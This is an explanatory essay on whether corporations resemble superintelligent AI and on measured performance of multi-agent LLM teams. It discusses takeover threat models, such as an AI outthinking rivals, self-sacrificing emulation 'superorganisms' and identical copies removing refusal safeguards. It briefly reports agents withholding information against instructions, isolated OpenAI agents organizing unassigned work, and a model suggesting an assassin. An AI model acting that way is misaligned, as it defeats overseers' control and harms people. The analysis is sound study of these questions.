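Chiang went further and wrote that fear of superintelligent AI reflects the attitudes of technology billionaires more than a real threat. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied that a likeness between two things isn't evidence that one of them will never exist. Stars resemble fusion power plants, for example, but that doesn't mean nobody will ever build such a plant. He added that the theory that such AI is dangerous came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom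 and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took it up later. Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was mainly criticizing capitalism. But if firms do harm because profit is an imperfect goal, a more capable machine with an imperfect goal should be more worrying than a firm.

### Corporations as a reason for reassurance

The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used the comparison for a different purpose. She took the usual argument that AI threatens human survival and replaced "AI system" with "corporation". Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

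1. According to the usual argument, superhuman systems that pursue goals unlike ours will probably take control of the future, with disastrous results.
2. Corporations can do things far beyond the ability of any individual, and they pursue goals.
3. Their goals are not the same as human goals.
4. Corporations cause problems, but hardly anyone expects them to end humanity.
5. Therefore the usual argument is wrong, or it leaves out something that makes AI more dangerous than a corporation.

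Grace's conclusion does not prove that AI is safe. It is reassuring only if advanced AI will resemble corporations in whatever has kept corporations under control. Grace herself thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she didn't see how anyone could be confident of disaster.

Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* accepts something like this premise. It describes corporations as sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been a great force for good and mostly obey the law. It predicts that machines will gradually take over running companies and follow the same rules, "at least for a while". It says governments with superintelligent machines will be much more dangerous, because governments make their own laws.

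### Three forms of superintelligence

Whether corporations are superhuman depends on what the word means. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds and far outperforms any existing group across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks far better.

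This definition requires a collective superintelligence to be far better than existing groups, so no existing corporation can qualify. That alone doesn't defeat Grace's argument, which needs only the weaker claim that corporations greatly outperform individuals. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, accepts that they do on jobs that can be split into many human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone. But it points out that no number of people could write an operating system in a minute. It also suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity. This is a guess, and Einstein needed help with the mathematics from his friend Marcel Grossmann.

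### Which tasks a company can divide

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, separates work that people can divide from work that must be done in sequence, as Brooks does. He also distinguishes how much work a system completes in a given time from how long it takes to respond. A computer disk sent by post can carry an enormous amount of data, but none of it arrives for days. A large company likewise gets through a great deal of work but can't react faster than the people in it.

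A company can also ask many people for ideas and use the best one. Suppose the quality of each person's idea follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The expected quality of the best of n independent ideas is

100 + 15·c(n)

where c(n) is the average height of the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.54 for ten people, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. The best idea therefore scores about 123, 138 and 149 respectively, so each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before.

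If people's ideas are correlated at ρ, the 15 becomes 15√(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.5, the best of a thousand ideas scores only about 134, less than the best of a hundred independent ones. The thousand people still do much better than a typical individual, but they will rarely come up with an idea that no individual could have had.

Someone also has to recognize the best idea. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a professional commentator took for a mistake, and AlphaGo won the game. A company of human Go players would probably have rejected that move even if one of them had suggested it. This limit matters less where a company can test ideas easily. A trading firm can use a price pattern that nobody understands, as long as the pattern keeps making money.

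Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Corporations vs. superintelligences* makes a similar distinction. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one engineer could, because thousands of people can work on different parts. But a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010 could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would still have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design. He notes that outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following, and that companies often seem to plan worse than their own chief executives.

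### Kasparov versus the World

A 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, and the "World Team" gives some idea of how well a crowd can plan. Anyone could join the team over the internet, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries did. They voted on each move, and the move with the most votes was played, even if it had less than half of them. Kasparov had 12 hours to choose each of his moves, and the World Team had 36 hours to analyze, discuss and vote.

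Microsoft, which hosted the game, worried that the crowd would blunder. Another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters in 1996. So Microsoft recruited four strong players, aged 14 to 19, to recommend moves, and set up a forum where voters could discuss the moves.

Irina Krush, who was 15 and already the US women's champion, was the most influential of the four. On the tenth move she found an idea that nobody had played in a recorded game, and persuaded another analyst, Elisabeth Paehtz, to recommend it too. It won 53 percent of the vote and led to a complicated position in which many commentators thought the World was at least equal. Krush also collected the forum's suggestions and the answers to them in one continually updated analysis, so people didn't have to repeat each other's work. Stronger players, including the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman,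 began to send her their ideas.

The World followed Krush's recommendation on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth. On the eighteenth, the other three official analysts preferred a different move, but hers, which Khalifman had found, won the vote 43 percent to 35. Kasparov won the game after 62 moves and four months. He said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

The World played far better than its average member could have, but a few experts accounted for most of the improvement. The crowd helped by checking the experts' analysis. On the nineteenth move, for example, the forum found a flaw in a recommendation from Khalifman's group of grandmasters. It is hard to say how much the other tens of thousands of voters added, and a team of Krush, Khalifman and twenty serious amateurs might have done as well.

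One game can't show whether a group could beat the best individual. If equal sides each win a quarter of their games and draw the rest, Kasparov would have had a 25 percent chance of beating a World team as good as he was. If he was clearly stronger, with a 60 percent chance of winning, his victory was only 2.4 times as likely as against an equal opponent, so it is weak evidence that he was stronger.

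The conditions also differed from those in a company. Kasparov played White, so he moved first, and he could read the World's plans on its public forum. He consulted two advisers, while some of the World's players used chess computers. The World could not choose its members or stop careless people from voting. A company that badly wanted to win might have hired Kasparov. It would also have selected the rest of its team, kept its plans private and let the best analysts decide.

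### Does it have to be better at everything?

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the early 2010s, thought organizations aren't superhuman intelligences because their skills are too narrow. He used the term to mean an agent at least as good as people at almost every skill they use to achieve their goals, including social manipulation and composing music. An oil company may drill wells better than any person, but it isn't the best at proving theorems or writing novels.

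The forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, which quotes Muehlhauser at length, defends the idea that organizations are superhuman. It argues that only skills relevant to an organization's goals should count. An oil company doesn't need to compose music, and can hire a composer if it ever does. The post also objects to counting only an organization's human brains, because most organizations also use computers.

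The first reply seems right if the concern is power. An AI that could outwit every government would be dangerous even if it wrote bad novels. But then strategy and persuasion matter most, and companies' advantage over talented individuals is least obvious in strategy.

The second reply changes the comparison from people working together to people and their computers. Yudkowsky chose 2010 for his Go example, and six years later a company did beat one of the world's best players, but by building AlphaGo, not by combining the judgement of its staff. If we count a company's computers as part of it, the company becomes more capable whenever its AI does. Its past good behaviour is then poor evidence about its future behaviour, because its most powerful part is new.

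### What keeps corporations under control

Even if corporations are superhuman in a useful sense, they may have been fairly safe for reasons that don't apply to AI. Yudkowsky points out that every corporation shares the world with other corporations of equal size, governments, a critical public and trading partners. All of them consist of people who think at the same speed and are about as intelligent. A firm that becomes too dangerous can therefore expect opponents who understand what it is doing and have time to respond, as when Parliament made even the East India Company submit to its authority.

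A corporation also depends on people who have their own interests. If a company murdered a rival's chief executive, it might gain customers, but the employees who arranged the murder would risk prison and get only a small part of the benefit. This is an agency problem for the company, but it protects everyone else. Suppose a criminal plan needs fifty people, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing or telling the police. The chance that all fifty cooperate is 0.9^50, or about half a percent.

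People in the same company often share the same excuses and fears, so their refusals aren't really independent. Tobacco companies misled the public about smoking for decades, and too few of their staff objected to stop them. Yudkowsky cites the industry as an example of companies acting like psychopaths, but thinks even its employees would refuse to help kill everyone, including themselves. Human members are therefore a better safeguard against human extinction than against ordinary harm to customers.

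An AI system might lack these safeguards. Yudkowsky expects that one could think much faster than people, improve its own methods of thinking, and run many copies that cooperate perfectly. It might also enlarge a single mind, whereas a company can only hire more people and have them talk to each other. If it got far enough ahead of its rivals, it would not need to bargain with them. These predictions about a hypothetical machine can't prove that AI will be dangerous. But no corporation can do any of these things with its human staff, so the good behaviour of corporations is not evidence against the predictions.

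### If advanced AI resembles an organization

Advanced AI might still be more like an organization than Yudkowsky expects. Grace argues that humans owe their power mainly to what they share with each other, not to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to fetch water, while an ordinary person today can buy drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project needed a huge workforce even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. By this reasoning, an AI somewhat cleverer than a person would probably have to work within the economy as a person does, and its power would depend partly on whether people let it own property, sign contracts or hold important jobs.

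The history of corporations would be a useful guide if there were many such AI systems, none were far ahead of the others, and they still depended on people for electricity, equipment and legal permission. We could then expect harms like those Stross describes, such as lobbying and damage to people outside the business, along with large benefits. Competition, liability and regulation would have a reasonable chance of limiting the harm if the systems were slow enough for courts and regulators to keep up. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, who counts corporations among the AIs that people have already made, wants to update the social contract so that they share responsibility for maintaining society. The same rules might then apply to corporations and AI systems.

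The comparison is less useful if AI systems together do far more thinking than any company. Grace points out that a set of AIs only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but one as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. One participant in *What is the relevance of profit per employee*, an online discussion of how powerful organizations are, compared a company's profit of $48 billion with a world economy of $70 trillion, of which it is about 0.07 percent. Profit is a crude measure of power, but every modern corporation has been a small part of the society around it, so nobody has seen how one would behave if it could outthink everyone else combined.

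## Measured performance of teams of AI agents

Researchers can test how team size affects results more directly with AI agents than with companies, because nobody can rerun a company's history with twice the staff. An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser, and several agents working on one task form a multi-agent system. Researchers can give the same task to one agent and to a team of eight, all using the same model, and repeat the test many times. They usually measure the resources used by counting tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

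### Six kinds of task on a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of task, model and team design. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and work on a computer's command line. Besides the single agent, there were four team designs:

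- Independent: the agents work separately, and the system pools their results.
- Decentralized: the agents exchange messages as equals.
- Centralized: one agent, the orchestrator, hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, but they can also talk to each other.

Every design had the same instructions, tools and computing budget, so the members of a team had to share a budget that a single agent could use alone.

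The best result was in financial analysis, where centralized teams scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. The worst was in the planning game, where independent teams scored 70 percent lower. These are relative changes, so if a single agent scored 40 percent, a team would score 72 percent with the largest gain and 12 percent with the largest loss.

The difference between the tasks resembles Brooks's distinction between reaping wheat and writing software. One agent can study a company's costs while another studies its sales. In the planning game, each step changes what is possible next, and all four team designs did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Web research was in between, with a gain of 9.2 percent for decentralized teams. Teams also struggled with tasks that needed many tools, such as office work with 16 tools, because each agent had too few tokens left to use them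 well.

When a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks, adding agents tended to make the results worse. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since an agent that scores 60 percent alone can't improve by 80.8 percent, but arithmetic doesn't explain why the teams did worse than one agent. Kim and colleagues explain the losses by arguing that a capable agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordination still takes effort.

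Independent teams amplified their members' errors 17.2 times, because nobody caught mistakes before they reached the final result. Centralized teams, whose orchestrator checked the work first, still amplified errors 4.4 times.

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how well a given team would perform. On data not used to build it, the model explained only about 37 percent of the variation in performance (R² = 0.373). But it identified the best of five designs in 87 percent of new cases, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. The results are therefore a better guide to which design suits a task than to how much a team will gain.

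The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The 45 percent threshold applies to a model's score on a task, and a newer model will exceed it on tasks where an older one benefited from help. Teams might then become useful on harder tasks that the newer model still often fails. Kim and colleagues found that generally the same designs worked better when they tried newer models, which suggests that this pattern will hold for longer than the specific scores.

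### One agent with the whole budget

A team might beat a single agent simply because it uses more computing. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), by Tran and Kiela of Stanford University, tests this with questions that take several steps to answer. For example, a model must work out who directed a film before it can find out where that director was born.

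Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same budget of tokens for thinking. According to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, the single agent was almost always the best or about equal to the best across four models and two sets of questions. Tran and Kiela attribute this to the information agents lose whenever they pass on results. A summary can't contain more about a question than the text it summarizes, so an agent that reads perfectly has nothing to gain from another agent's notes.

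Real models can overlook facts in the middle of a long text, and they get worse at picking out what matters as the text grows. When Tran and Kiela deliberately corrupted the text, structured teams did better than the single agent at high levels of corruption. Teams also helped weaker models more, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that capable agents gain less from working in teams. Debate, in which agents criticize each other's answers, was the strongest team design.

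These tests covered only reasoning about text, without tools. They also did not score speed, although finishing sooner is one of the main reasons to divide work. Testing with equal budgets shows whether a team uses computing more efficiently, but a user with money to spare may care more about the best result possible at any budget.

### Thirty agents that count as two

If agents make the same mistakes, adding more of them provides little new information. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how the correlation between agents' answers changes as a team grows. They model it as

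ρ = c·N^(−d)

where N is the number of agents, c sets the level of correlation, and d describes how fast it falls as the team grows. Putting this into the formula for the effective number of members gives

n_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−d))

If d is 0, the correlation stays the same and the effective number never passes 1/c. If d is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps rising, but more and more slowly. If d is 1 or more, it eventually grows in proportion to team size.

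Most of the experiments used small open models from three families, in teams of up to 30. Each agent answered a question alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate version, it received the other agents' answers before revising. In a second version, it received only its own earlier answer, and in a third, it received answers to unrelated questions as a placebo.

On hard arithmetic problems, agents that revised alone had c of about 0.33 and d of about 0.25, so thirty of them counted as roughly 6. With debate, c rose to 0.57 and d fell to about 0, so thirty agents counted as fewer than 2, and adding more would hardly have helped. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the agents agreed so often before they talked that thirty of them gave hardly more variety than one.

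Low variety isn't always bad, because a team that unanimously gives the right answer also scores 1 on this measure. The measure also can't exceed 4 on a question with four possible answers. Debate corrected more answers than it spoiled, but this didn't make up for the teams' low variety, since they were no more accurate than agents that had revised without seeing each other's work. Looking at the question again raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and the gain differed by at most 3 points between agents working alone and agents in a debate. On the arithmetic problems, even the placebo worked about as well as showing agents their own earlier answers.

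The only change that got past the ceiling was mixing models from different families, whose mistakes overlap less, much like adding analysts who make different mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna could also predict the effective size of a team of thirty from tests of teams of five or fewer, with an average error of at most 12 percent. That could save money, but they checked the pattern only briefly on a larger commercial model and tested questions with short answers, not long projects.

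### More agents in the same conversation

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) built agents on a single model, gave each its own personality, beliefs and expertise, and put one to eight of them in a group discussion. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything the others had written, and then the first agent gave the team's answer.

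Discussion did not help models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With models of 70 or 72 billion parameters, accuracy often rose at first and then fell. Large teams hurt accuracy most in reasoning subjects such as formal logic, while team size had less effect on questions about facts.

Doubling the number of agents in such a discussion roughly quadruples the reading, much as the number of channels grows in Brooks's worst case. Four agents write 12 messages in three rounds, and if each agent reads all the earlier messages before writing, they read 66 messages in total. Eight agents write 24 messages and read 276.

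Longer conversations could also have caused the decline, since models handle long texts poorly. To test this, Li and colleagues added meaningless filler so that every team had the same amount to read. Accuracy still rose and then fell as teams grew. In abstract algebra, it was 61 percent with two agents, 73 with four and 65 with eight.

Those figures come from only 17 questions, each asked three times. Out of 51 answers, the teams got 31, 37 and 33 right, so the fall from the peak was four answers. One of the large models had a larger drop in a reasoning subject, 27 percentage points between one agent and eight, which is harder to attribute to chance. The finding that adding agents can lower accuracy is therefore more convincing than any particular best team size. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Qian and others in which performance kept rising, though ever more slowly, as networks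 grew to a thousand agents or more. Those agents exchanged information only with their neighbours in the network, so they didn't have to read everything.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for the best team size for software development by having teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. The researchers treat eight as the most efficient size.

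That conclusion doesn't follow if every team builds the same application. Suppose one agent uses 100,000 tokens and eight agents use 400,000 between them. Each agent uses half as many tokens, but the application takes four times as many. Total token use rose with team size throughout the experiment, so the smallest team used the fewest tokens. A larger team might have produced better software or finished sooner, but this part of the study did not measure either.

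Wu and colleagues then tried a remedy that Brooks had proposed for human programmers, organizing the team like a surgical team, with specialists supporting one person in charge. A coordinator agent divides the work, and the specialists mostly communicate through it, which cuts the channels among eight agents from 28 to about 7. The software was about as good as that of other multi-agent systems and used a similar number of tokens, but it took longer to produce, perhaps partly because the specialists had to wait for the coordinator.

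### Agents that don't help each other

Losing information between agents is a coordination problem, but some teams also fail because their members don't do what would help the group. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten agents, all running the same model, hold different pieces of information. Each has two tasks at a time, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents have. An agent that sends a piece also keeps it, and a public directory lists who has what. The instructions tell every agent to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue.

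The best strategy is simply to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A program that did this finished 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 percent of that total, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 percent, and o3, a stronger model than o3-mini, reached only 17 percent.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one test the system made all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer them; in the other it answered all the requests, and the agents had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows the results for six of the eight models, as a percentage of the best possible total.

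| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

With automatic replies, o3 scored 95 percent, so it could play the game well when it received the information. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did badly mainly because their agents withheld information. In the weaker teams, the agents' written reasoning often included deliberate decisions not to share, which supports this conclusion. But GPT-4.1-mini did badly at both halves of the exchange.

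The result for o3-mini is puzzling, however, because its agents answered about 95 percent of requests in the normal game, yet automating the requests cut their score by two thirds. Unwillingness to share would not by itself explain the drop, since more requests should not make unwilling agents finish fewer tasks. The automated system asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, and the agents may have coped badly with so many messages. The experiment therefore separates unwillingness from inability less cleanly than its design suggests.

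Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's general ability and its score in the game. They tested only eight models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and the result doesn't rule out a link between ability and cooperation. It does show that a capable model can't be relied on to cooperate just because it is told to.

Two simple changes improved the teams' performance. Spelling out the best strategy roughly doubled the output of models that had trouble playing the game, and giving agents a small bonus for sharing information helped the teams that had withheld it. Agents had lost nothing by sharing even before the bonus, so they were responding to their own scores as well as to the goal in their instructions.

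Agents may also cooperate when nobody wants them to. Imas and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from each other organized joint work that nobody had assigned.

### Research and programming on a larger scale

Companies have reported much larger gains than those in most of these experiments. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent plans a search and gives parts of it to other agents, which work at the same time. Anthropic said that a team led by its Claude Opus 4 model, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 doing the searches, scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 stock index. This task is easy to divide because an agent can look up one company's board without knowing another's.

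Anthropic said that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. Anthropic acknowledged that token use explained most of the variation in performance on a public test of web research. Some of the 90 percent gain therefore probably came from using more tokens, but the published figures can't show how much. Anthropic also warned that most programming tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on at the same time than research tasks do.

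Two programming projects from early 2026 went further. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, reported in January that hundreds of agents had worked for about a week on a new web browser and written more than a million lines of code. In its first attempt, which failed, the agents worked as equals and used a shared file to claim tasks. They kept their claims for too long, and twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then made some agents planners, which created tasks, and others workers, which completed them without having to coordinate with each other.

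The number of lines of code is a poor measure of what the agents achieved. Programmers who examined the published code found that it did not build properly at first and used existing software for some important parts. Cursor's account of its failed attempt may be more informative, since the company had little reason to invent it.

In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler, a program that turns code in the C language into instructions for a processor. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000 in computing. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long and could build the Linux operating system. It depended on GCC, an established compiler, for part of the code that starts Linux on some computers, and the programs it produced were slow.

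Carlini's agents did well at first because the compiler had to pass many separate tests, and each agent could work on a different one. Compiling Linux was a single large task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents did no better than one. Carlini solved this by using GCC to compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. Each agent then worked on different files and found different bugs.

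People contributed a lot to both projects. Carlini designed the tests and changed the setup whenever the agents got stuck, and Cursor's staff reorganized the team. Carlini also had an existing compiler to check against, which nobody would have for a wholly new kind of product. Neither company reported what a single agent could have done with the same budget, so the projects don't show how much of the success came from teamwork. They do show that large teams of agents can produce large programs when the work divides well and a machine can check it.

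Less carefully prepared systems often fail. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mert Cemri and others in which multi-agent systems failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks. The causes included agents working at cross purposes, information lost between agents, and poor checking. A high failure rate alone doesn't show that one agent would have done better, since the tasks may have been hard.

### Estimates of the scaling exponent

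In a podcast interview on 17 September 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown credited coordination between agents with less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs by the most advanced AI systems, according to Imas and colleagues. He gave more weight to a single agent's ability to work on a problem for a long time. OpenAI researchers have run thousands of agents at once on open mathematical problems, but have found it hard to train them to divide the work. The agents tend to end up working separately. Brown's figure is a rough judgement that people outside the company can't check.

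In his essay *Swarm scaling*, from the same month, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the output of a team of agents grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, according to Imas and colleagues. Doubling the number of agents would then raise output by 39 to 60 percent, and a hundred agents would produce between 9 and 23 times as much as one. Imas and colleagues, drawing partly on Ord, estimate that adding agents yields roughly half the return of letting a single agent reason for longer.

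Most of the controlled experiments are consistent with an exponent well below 1, but a single range can't describe tasks as different as financial analysis and the planning game. Kim and colleagues found that on some tasks a team does worse than one agent, which no positive exponent can represent. The exponent could also change as companies train models to work together, since most of the agents in these experiments ran on models trained mainly to work alone.

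Imas and colleagues add that Ord's range probably understates the economic value of a team because it leaves out speed. Suppose a hundred agents use ten times as much computing in total as one agent would need for the same job. Each does a tenth as much computing as the single agent, so if they all work at once, they can finish a month's work in three days. A company racing its rivals might pay ten times as much for that speed, just as IBM needed thousands of man-years to finish OS/360 before it became obsolete.

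## Whether copies of one AI would avoid the costs of human organizations

Some writers expect later teams of AI agents to do far better than those in the experiments, because a company can copy a program exactly but not an employee. If copies of one AI avoided the costs that limit firms and ministries, human organizations would be a poor guide to how large or powerful an AI organization could become.

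### Superorganisms and copied managers

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software that imitates human brains closely enough to do almost any job. An owner could copy such an emulation cheaply, and the copies would go on to have different experiences and interact with one another. Shulman argued that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. For example, if an emulation accepts deletion once it has finished its task, its owner can give the computing time to a more useful copy, whereas an emulation that resists deletion has to be guarded or paid.

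Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, in a summary on the forum LessWrong, say that most of a superorganism's advantages come from how easy it is to duplicate emulations and keep those with useful traits. Shulman thought superorganisms might be more likely to override human values, but might also help solve global coordination problems. In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent programs in general and compared the groups to social insects. The argument is about what competition would favour over time, so it doesn't show that the first copies would behave this way.

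In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs that can do almost anything a person can. In this scenario, Google could run a million copies of its best engineers, with all their judgement and experience, and replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive. A central model would absorb what every copy learned. Patel claims that the principal-agent problem inside the company would disappear because all the copies would follow one plan. He is only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

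Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why excellent corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Gwern answers that because corporations consist of people, they can't replicate themselves and may not even stay the same as they age. A retailer that opens another shop, for example, still can't duplicate the people in its head office.

Copying an AI that already knows a job would remove the need to train new workers. In Brooks's example, a team of three has two months left to do nine man-months of work. The manager adds two people, and the project still finishes late because someone has to train them. If the manager could instead add copies of two people already on the team, with their memories of the project, the five workers would have ten man-months to do the work. They would finish on time as long as dividing up the work again took no more than one man-month.

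### A model with a threshold

Imas and colleagues separate competence, which is how well workers do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work with one another. All three work at Google DeepMind, though they present the model as academic work and not as a company forecast. In their example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

L · e^(1.75m/(1+m)) · (1+m)^(c−1)

where L is competence and c is the workers' average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. The last factor is the loss from having more colleagues to deal with, as long as c is below 1.

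To find the best size, take the logarithm of this formula and set its derivative with respect to m to zero. This gives 1.75/(1+m)² = (1−c)/(1+m), so the best size is

m* = 1.75/(1−c) − 1

Competence multiplies output by the same amount at every size, so it cancels out. With L set to 1, the formulas give the following results.

| Coordination (c) | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size |
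|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1.00 | no limit | approaches 5.8 |

An AI twice as competent would double every figure in the last column and leave the best firm sizes unchanged. Near the threshold, c affects firm size far more than productivity. Raising c from 0.99 to 1 removes the limit on size but adds only about 6 percent to output per worker. Above 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, though slowly at first. With c at 1.05, growing from a thousand copies to a million would raise output per copy by about 41 percent.

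In the model, one giant AI firm then supplies almost everything in a very large market. In a small market, limited demand restricts the AI firm, and firms with human workers can survive. If coordination improves further, the AI firm may need fewer copies, because a smaller workforce can make everything customers will buy.

Imas and colleagues build this threshold into the model and say that whether and when AI will cross it is an empirical question. For large firms, c plays the same role as the scaling exponent β, so Ord's early estimate of 0.48 to 0.68 would put current agents well below the threshold. With those values, the formula gives an optimal team size of 2.4 to 4.5 agents, but the 1.75 used in it is only illustrative. Imas and colleagues add that regulation, competition between AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid contracts would probably prevent a single firm from taking over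 in practice.

The model also combines all obstacles to working together into one number, but copying could greatly reduce some of them while leaving others unchanged or making them worse.

### Private interest

Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that developers could in principle train AI agents not to shirk, which would make much supervision unnecessary. But they warn that developers can't be sure what goals an agent has ended up with. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also suggested hiring an assassin when a user was having trouble with a spouse.

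Identical weights don't guarantee identical aims either. If a buyer and a seller each use a copy of a model that tries to get the best deal for its user, the two copies will be opponents. Inside a company, one copy may be told to build a product and another to cut the product's budget. The agents in Yadav and colleagues' game all ran the same model and were told to maximize the group's revenue, yet some withheld information. Patel also expects companies to specialize their copies, which would then have different weights.

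The way a company shares out resources could bring back lobbying. For example, Patel considers giving departments more money and computing power when they perform well. An agent that wants more computing power has the same reason to exaggerate its results as a division manager in a conglomerate, unless its training prevents this.

Copying can spread unwanted goals as easily as useful skills. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines make either goods for people or more machines. Some of the machines tend to multiply faster than they should, and nobody can reliably tell them from the rest. In the long run these machines take over, and human consumption falls to zero. Real companies would have more ways to notice the problem than the people in this model.

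If copies did share one goal, outsiders would lose a safeguard. If one refusal is enough to stop a criminal plan, fifty people who each independently have a 10 percent chance of refusing will almost always stop it. Fifty copies that have the same 10 percent chance but all make the same decision would go ahead 90 percent of the time.

### Lost information

Imas and colleagues note that copies of a model could pass on their complete working state, such as all the code they have written and every step of an unfinished proof. Patel expects copies to exchange the model's internal numerical representations instead of words, with almost no misunderstanding. This could remove much of the loss of information in Williamson's hierarchy, where each layer garbles the message a little.

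A copy still has to process what it receives. Suppose a thousand copies each write 1,000 words an hour and read everything the others write. Each must read about a million words an hour, and together they read about a billion. To avoid this, the company has to decide which copies need which information, and it may fail to send a copy something that later turns out to matter. Patel mentions in a footnote that a narrow channel could be useful, because it forces the sender to compress information into an insight.

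Perfect transmission also cannot convey facts that nobody has noticed, which was part of Hayek's case against central planning. A company with millions of copies could watch far more machines, suppliers and customers than a Soviet ministry could. But it would have to place the copies where they can observe the facts, and either let them act on what they find or have them wait for an answer from above.

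### Attention at the top

Patel thinks that an AI chief executive could read every piece of code and answer every customer, because its attention would be limited only by the number of computers running it. As long as people keep the most important decisions, their own attention may still limit the organization. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models a manager whose routine work AI can speed up but who must still make some decisions personally. Each subordinate takes up a share of the manager's time equal to

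f + (t − f)/(1 + γK)

where t is the share without AI, K is the amount of AI, γ is how effective it is, and f is the part that AI can't reduce. As K grows, the share falls towards f, and the number of subordinates a manager can handle approaches 1/f.

Suppose each subordinate takes 10 percent of a manager's time today, and cheaper coordination can't reduce that below 2 percent. The manager can then go from ten subordinates to almost fifty, which would cut an organization of 100,000 workers from five layers to three. If the irreducible part, f, were zero, cheaper coordination would let a manager's team grow without limit. Farach, who works at Microsoft, assumes values for f and has not measured it in real firms.

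An organization could escape this limit by letting copies of an AI make the decisions too, but two copies of a chief executive can approve conflicting plans. The company must then either keep the copies in constant agreement, which itself takes coordination, or give one copy the final say, which leaves decisions waiting for that copy.

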